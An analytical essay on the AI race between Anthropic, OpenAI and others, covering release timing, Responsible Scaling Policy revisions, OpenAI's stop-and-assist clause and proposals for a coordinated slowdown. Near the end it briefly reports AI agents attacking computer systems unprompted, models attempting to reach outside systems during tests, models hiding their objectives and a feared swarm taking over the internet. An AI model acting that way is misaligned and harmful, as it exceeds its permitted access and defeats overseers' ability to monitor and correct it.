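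Critics compare what happened with a world without Anthropic. In that world, Altman would have heard no rumours of its model, and OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to release ChatGPT, three and a half months later than it did. On that comparison, rumours of Anthropic's unreleased model sped up the race by about as long as Anthropic had chosen to delay its release.

The critics make the right comparison for the net-effect premise, because that premise concerns the lab's existence. Their evidence is reasonably good but not conclusive. Reuters relied on four unnamed people, though they agreed on specific details. Managers had considered March but had not settled on it, and some other rival might have alarmed Altman in the meantime. Reuters concluded only that the boom "might not have arrived so quickly" without the rivalry.

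Releasing ChatGPT three and a half months early did not bring powerful AI forward by the same amount, because OpenAI had already finished training the more capable GPT-4 in August 2022. The early release showed the public, investors and Google roughly what OpenAI could do, and they responded with money and effort. That response matters, but most of it would have come in the spring anyway. It might even have been stronger then, since people would have seen the chatbot and GPT-4 on the same day. Some of the attention was also useful. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT alerted regulators to risks that Amodei had worried about for years.

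Amodei compares his choice to hold Claude back to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. He told Perrigo that he suspected it "was the right thing to do", but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In this case, holding back still alarmed a competitor. A lab can keep a model from customers far more easily than it can hide the model's existence from a competitor, especially when their employees used to work together. According to the wiki page *Timeline of Anthropic*, selected partners got access to Claude in late 2022, which would have made secrecy harder still, though it is unclear from the page whether this was before the rumours.

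The comparison fits later events less well. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back a much newer model, Mythos, for four months. Amodei includes this among the decisions that cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. But by 2026 several labs were releasing advanced models every few months, so it is hard to identify one rival whose plans might show the delay's effect. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions had real costs, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic was forced to make them by considerations the public couldn't easily see.

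### Rivals that redirect each other

Since ChatGPT's release, OpenAI and Anthropic have influenced each other. According to a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail, Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for writing software. OpenAI, which earns much of its revenue from consumers, then focused more on businesses and put more resources into Codex, its own coding tool.

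Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena compares AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that "OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". The same pattern appeared in their plans to go public. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially, and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman had clashed with his finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready in time, and told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could.

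OpenAI would very likely have worked on coding without Anthropic, since it already had Codex and businesses were willing to pay. Anthropic probably changed the order of OpenAI's priorities and how urgently it pursued them. Some of the resources came from other work, so total effort may have grown less than the effort on coding did. The shift would still concern anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, because better coding tools speed up AI research in a way that better shopping assistants do not.

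The evidence is weaker for Google. Zarkesh asserts that Anthropic pushed both Google and OpenAI towards self-improving AI. As a former insider he may be right, but he doesn't identify a specific decision that Google changed. DeepMind was also a serious competitor before Anthropic existed.

Anthropic's size now allows a more direct argument about its effect on the race. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of the company's actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, heavy spending on speeding up its research, and the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business, and that a good fraction of Calvin's complaints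 followed from the strategy Anthropic had held for many years.

He is right that they follow from the strategy, but that is what critics object to. It is harder to tell how much of this activity Anthropic has added to the total. Factories can make only so many advanced chips in a year, so if Anthropic had not bought its share, OpenAI or Google would probably have bought some of it. In the short run, a new competitor might even slow its rivals down by taking chips they wanted. Over several years, though, orders of that size give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Researchers are also scarce in the short run, but their number grows as high salaries attract students. A lab that at first mostly took chips and researchers from its rivals can therefore add a good deal to the supply of both later.

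### What a short lead shows

Defenders of the labs can point to how close the competitors have become. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. In it, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". They are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If any one of these companies had vanished in late 2026, another would apparently have soon reached the same point.

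That argument is strong when applied to removing a lab today, with at least two others close behind, but much weaker when applied to founding one in 2015 or 2021, because the followers did not get where they are independently. The labs read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and see which products succeed. Examples include Amodei's move to reasoning models and Google's large language models after GPT-3. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, as Zarkesh complained. Labs that are now close behind might have taken much longer without a leader to copy.

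The gap between leader and follower measures how long companies take to imitate something they have seen. They would have taken at least that long on their own, and nobody knows how much longer. The difference may be small where a method was obvious and everyone was already working on it. But training a language model on ten thousand chips was not obvious in 2019, when many of OpenAI's own researchers doubted that it would work.

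The copying argument also has a limit that critics tend to overlook. If each lab learns from the others, removing one takes away only its own discoveries, and the rest keep learning from each other. Anthropic followed OpenAI in chatbots and reasoning models, so its absence would have slowed progress in those two areas only a little, whatever it contributed to coding.

### A pause of six weeks and a delay of two or three days

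In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The only recent attempt to estimate the effect of one lab's restraint comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it examines this decision. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He and his colleagues think this is a slight underestimate.

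The figure comes from a computer model of AI progress, which simulates how developers gain from more computing power and better methods, and how AI systems speed up research as they become able to do more of it. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the forecasters run the model with a wide range of assumptions, compare the dates with and without the delay, and report the middle result.

The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, while its researchers kept working. When training starts in January, they can use whatever they have discovered in the meantime. The new model should therefore be better than the one they would have started in November, which makes up for much of the lost time.

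A comparison in the same article supports this explanation. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If that rule applied throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development, the forecasters expect it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Fourteen days has a larger effect than six weeks because the rule applies to every new model and interrupts the process in which each model helps build the next. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has proposed as law, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

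Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland can both be right, because a lab that leads by three months gives up half its lead by waiting six weeks, while everyone else gains two or three days. That is a bad trade for the lab, which helps explain why even people who want AI to slow down rarely slow down alone.

The estimate is worthless for judging Anthropic's whole history. If a six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by two or three days, then scaling up to the company's nearly six years of existence, about fifty times as long, suggests that Anthropic might have brought dangerous AI forward by three to five months. A defender could take comfort in that modest figure, but the pause held up only one step at one company, whose researchers, computers and products all stayed in place. If Anthropic had never existed, those researchers would have worked somewhere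 else or left the field, and investors would have put their money into other companies or industries. Altman would not have heard rumours about Claude in 2022, and OpenAI would not have had Claude Code to answer in 2025.

Effects of that kind can build on one another over the years, whereas a six-week pause gives a rival hardly any reason to change its plans. They might add up to much more than five months, or to less if other people would have filled the gap quickly. The forecasters did not set out to estimate this total, and it cannot be estimated from a model of one delayed training run.

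### What rivals adopted

The benefits of a careful lab are as hard to measure as the harm. A founder who says that rivals would have built powerful AI anyway also has to consider whether those rivals would have adopted the lab's safety measures anyway.

The clearest example of adoption is a policy that ties a company's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and Amodei hoped it would put pressure on competitors. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Perrigo quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic was trying to move the whole field to a place "where everyone can be the good guy".

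The order of events fits his account, but Anthropic was not the only influence. The evaluation group now called METR had developed the idea and was recommending it to several labs. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced in October that it was working on its own version. Anthropic's rivals would therefore probably have published something within a year or so even if Anthropic had not. By going first, Anthropic gave them an example to copy and made it more embarrassing to have no policy. This may have led them to publish some months earlier and to adopt stricter policies.

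Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Perrigo that such commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He thought governments had to make rules to back them up. California has since done part of this with SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, so they can no longer simply drop the practice. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing it when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company, and that it argued for a stronger version.

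Supporting the bill may be the strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor, because a law also binds companies that would never copy a rival voluntarily. A large AI company's support also makes it harder for the others to claim that no company could comply. But a state senator wrote the bill, and the groups that sponsored it don't train any models. Evidently people without a lab could make a lot of progress, so the leverage premise holds only if Anthropic added something they couldn't.

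Published research has spread more widely, though its effects are mixed. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers jointly wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF, and within a few years nearly every chatbot developer was using the method. It makes a model more likely to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It also turned language models into products people would pay for, and ChatGPT would have been much less attractive without it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people in the field debated whether RLHF was "really" safety research, and argued that it was, because later methods depended on it.

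Anthropic's Constitutional AI followed the same course. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had used the approach in training its V3 model. A rival that Anthropic particularly distrusts had adopted one of its safety methods, as a race to the top should encourage. DeepSeek valued the method mainly because people preferred the resulting answers. The methods that spread fastest seem to be those that also improve the product. Labs give up little by adopting them, but rivals would also have had a commercial reason to invent them. In the earlier inequality, the same paper can add to both *b*, the risk that a lab removes by influencing others, and *s*, the risk that the lab adds through haste.

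According to Amodei, recruits tell other companies which practice made them choose Anthropic, which may give those companies a reason to adopt measures that don't improve the product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that candidates know what Anthropic hopes to hear and may name a practice to show that they fit in. Another company could then adopt the practice because it overestimates how much recruits care about it. He thinks the effects are usually good, and if the practice is useful, a rival that adopts it for a mistaken reason still makes its models safer.

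More recently, Anthropic has had some success with larger requests. It has begun working with the outside evaluators it had promised to admit, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He called on AI companies to slow down on a Saturday in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). They probably would not have answered a university professor so quickly.

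That is real leverage, and Anthropic probably has more of it because it is at the front. But agreeing in public requires very little of a company, and the companies wanted the government to make a slowdown binding on everyone. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's rivals respond to more than its safety practices. He argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, induces the others to run both races, and he considers its idea of the "top" far from safe enough. The record supports at least his first point. OpenAI followed Anthropic's safety policy with its own in three months, and it responded to mere rumours of an Anthropic chatbot by releasing one in two weeks.

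## Promises to stop or slow down

A lab that joins the AI race to make it safer may have to choose between slowing down and keeping its position. OpenAI and Anthropic both foresaw this and wrote down when they would stop or slow down. OpenAI's promise was more generous because it offered to help a competitor win.

### OpenAI's offer to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a race in the last stages before AGI. In what is known as the stop-and-assist clause, it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was about to build AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

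The promise was a serious answer to the danger of a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is less likely when there are fewer teams and less hostility between them, and a lab that stopped competing to help the leader would reduce both. But the promise fits badly with the OpenAI founders' wish for a second lab as a counterweight, so that nobody would control AGI alone. Keeping it would have put their people behind a single project just as that project was about to succeed.

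The trigger is hard to apply because it requires estimating a competitor's chance of building AGI within two years, although competitors keep their best work secret and people disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI would also have to conclude that it was behind, which a lab confident in its own research will be slow to do.

OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a project was "value-aligned", or by what test, so the decision was its own. Its leaders would have to decide that a competitor shared their values just as that competitor was about to beat them. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the labs are racing "because of who they're afraid of", which is nearly always each other. If that is right, the clause applies only to a kind of competitor that the labs' founders hardly believe in. If OpenAI's founders had thought Google was value-aligned in 2015, they would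 have had little reason to start OpenAI.

OpenAI still presented the clause as evidence of its good incentives. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists it next to the cap on investors' returns, which the company gave up in its 2025 restructuring. OpenAI has never announced that a project met the test, and the public doesn't know whether its leaders ever discussed applying it to anyone. Anthropic would have been an obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it to be more careful, but OpenAI kept competing with it.

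The promise is missing from the principles that Altman published in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter apparently stayed on OpenAI's website for some time afterwards, so the company may never have formally withdrawn the clause. Altman also gave a reason to drop it that month, when he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes that would not want to give the leading project more help. A competitor would be unwise to rely on a promise that OpenAI has left out of its current principles, even if the clause still formally stands.

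### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised to pause if its own models became too dangerous, regardless of which lab was ahead. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of, for example, a biological attack, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

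Each level called for stricter security and testing. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them but could not yet meet those requirements. It defined scaling to include making models more capable through better algorithms as well as more computing power.

Anthropic also said that it might relax its safeguards if, say, defences against biological weapons improved, but not because competitors' models were just as dangerous. It wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis posted by the research institute GovAI, found only a narrow exception in this version of the policy, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

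Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

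Anthropic had already weakened the promise in the second version, from October 2024, by widening the exception to let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and note that it was in a footnote. They also write that many people took the commitment to pause as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

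The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, the company developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Its staff had a reason to finish the safeguards in time because the company would otherwise have had to hold a model back. They met the deadline, and the company considered the burden reasonable.

### What version 3 removed

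On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the commitment to pause. The new version, 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the first group and moved more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, to the second. It wrote of these industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

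Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful safety research. In 2026 the rival-will-build-it argument, which had been a reason to enter the race in 2021, became a reason not to promise to leave it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen" but withdrew the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

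Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had found it hard to tell when a model had reached its danger thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The American government had also become less interested in regulating AI. Some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since a RAND report called the highest level of security for models "currently not possible".

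The difficulty of telling when a threshold has been crossed is a good reason to revise the policy, because a promise is of little use if nobody knows when it applies. The impossibility of some safeguards is a weaker reason. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever it could not meet its own requirements, and that promise applies most clearly to a requirement nobody can meet.

Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

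| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | To delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
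| At least one competitor is close and careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | Nothing specific about delay |

Anthropic also promises to try to match any better safeguard a competitor has adopted, if the cost is similar, but it does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

When the founders of these labs started them, they had in mind a close race against somebody less careful, and no promise covers that case. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence about such cases to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the wording in the July edition, the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where its specific commitments do not apply. Anthropic described the change as mostly a clarification, and it leaves the company free to continue after considering a pause.

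This freedom has one useful check. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its competitors are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. It must also publish a comparison with those competitors, though it can redact parts. Outsiders can then at least dispute Anthropic's opinion of its competitors.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to think better of it. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to play down the risk it was adding. They also value the regular risk reports that Anthropic now promises, but note that it will largely be "grading its own homework".

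They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have hurt the company so much that politicians and competitors might have taken the danger seriously. Admitting in a report that the risk is too high, but releasing the model anyway, won't have the same effect. They also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

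Other observers were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by labs as worthless. Amodei has defended the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic was honest in saying that it would not pause alone. But it had spent more than two years presenting the pause as proof that it was different from its competitors, who are unlikely to believe its next promise as readily.

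### Why such promises are hard to keep

A lab founded to keep a worse rival from leading may give that rival the lead if it keeps an unconditional promise to stop. If the promise instead depends on what rivals do, it lapses when they are close and careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's promise to delay, for example, applies only while it is well ahead, so a careless competitor can end it by catching up.

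According to a list by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic commented after the White House's accord on superintelligence that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Anyone who took the comment literally could never agree to a pause that might lose them the lead.

The harm from pausing alone is easy to exaggerate, however. Suppose that a rival's AI would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a careful lab's AI would bring a 12% risk with finished safeguards and an 18% risk without them. Each lab has an even chance of leading. If the careful lab pauses to finish its safeguards, its chance of leading falls to 10%, and the overall risk is 19.2%. If it carries on without them, the overall risk is 19%, which is only slightly lower.

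In this invented case, staying in the race lowers the overall risk by only a fifth of a percentage point. A pause would easily lower it more if it persuaded the rival to be slightly more careful or a government to act. The answer changes if the lab keeps most of its safety advantage without the missing safeguards. If its own risk rises only to 14%, carrying on lowers the overall risk to 17%, and a pause would give up a much larger reduction. A lab that refuses to pause is therefore assuming it would be much safer than its rival even without the safeguards it had considered necessary.

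Rivals can escape the dilemma if each promises to stop or slow down as long as the others do. They must agree on what to limit, and each must be able to check that the others comply. The labs began to discuss both requirements in the autumn of 2026.

### A call to slow down together

In June, Anthropic said that "it would be good for the world to have the option to slow" AI development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). The company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

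On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Pacing the frontier, as he used the term, meant slowing gains in capability so that safety work could keep up, without halting training. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked computer systems unprompted. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

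He proposed that every frontier lab admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, because the other steps required others to agree.

Altman and Musk, who had faced each other in court that spring, both responded favourably to the essay. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

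This weakens the claim that competitors cannot cooperate. But the talks raised an antitrust problem. The law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, because such agreements usually harm customers, and some legal experts think a coordinated pause could violate it. Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, perhaps by granting waivers. Lehane did not expect to need a waiver, and pointed out that airlines may already share sensitive safety information. His example supports sharing information about dangerous models better than agreeing to train fewer of them.

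Others suspected the labs' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". Their suspicion is reasonable because rules written by the leading labs could keep newcomers out. But labs that sincerely wanted to slow down together would have to ask for much the same things, so the requests don't prove bad faith.

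### Something to measure

Limiting progress also requires a way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of his company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and suggested it as a shared measure. He acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for common safety measures was more urgent. Under the proposal, as Kaplan explains it, each lab would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until the lab was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

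Each lab could adopt such limits by itself, which might reduce the antitrust problem. The figures were also immediately informative. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. That supports Amodei's belief that progress had sped up, though it comes from 13 models by one company, tested on text from its own code.

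On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return. Days earlier, Zarkesh had complained that Anthropic, his former employer, was too suspicious of OpenAI to answer such gestures properly, so the reply is some evidence that the two companies can reciprocate. Kaplan nevertheless sees drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models considerably more capable. The two companies have so far exchanged only information, which commits neither of them to slow down.

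### What Anthropic did alone

Between Amodei's two essays, Anthropic had to tell investors which safety measures it would take without its competitors. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the company would give evaluators access but would not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development on its own. This is close to the position in version 3 of its safety policy.

Five weeks later, Anthropic did somewhat more than the prospectus had led investors to expect. Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and that evaluators had started work. The delay was voluntary and no competitor had promised to match it, so it is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone. But Amodei estimated that the leading American companies are a few months apart, so Anthropic could expect to keep its place. Forecasters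 also thought the delay would put off dangerous AI by only two or three days.

Anthropic has taken other steps that slowed it down less. In October, according to Herbst, it cut off live internet access for all its internal model tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught attempts to reach outside systems. This resembles the 2023 promise on a small scale, since the company stopped something specific until a safeguard worked, whatever its competitors were doing.

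Amodei's remark that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely also includes no condition about rivals. But the decision would depend on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and their evidence may become less reliable as the danger grows. Nolan found a warning in the S-1 that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

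### Who should set the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting Amodei decide any of this. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but not "worried enough to delay going public". He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and are "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". The history of the company's promise to pause supports his claim about revision.

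Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, he expects the money will probably come from people with a stake in it. He thinks the arrangement would be less like bank supervision than like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which collapsed in a fraud scandal.

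These are strong reasons not to rely on evaluators whom a company can dismiss. Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the essay Karpf was criticising, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab. In November Amodei outlined a law that would also require risk assessments and audits, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

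The labs answer their critics that only a law can bind everyone. This is the right kind of answer to the dilemma, because a company that slows down under a law does not lose its lead to domestic competitors, who must slow down too. Such a law would not bind China, which is why Amodei also wants talks with Beijing. Williams and Freund reasonably conclude that a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should push hard for strong regulation, and in March they thought Anthropic's efforts fell short.

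Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress, which leaked in October. Calvin objected that it would override important state laws and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz found it stronger than the rival FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than passing nothing. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would require the leading labs to submit to independent audits. Karpf's question about who decides also applies to any law the companies help to write.

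The law may also come late. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, warned that passing anything soon would be difficult. Herbst, citing Axios and Decrypt, writes that executives at the leading labs believe no regulation can pass now and are preparing for the rules politicians will want after a first catastrophe. A lab that expects no law before a catastrophe cannot use the need for a law as a reason to delay deciding when it would stop on its own.
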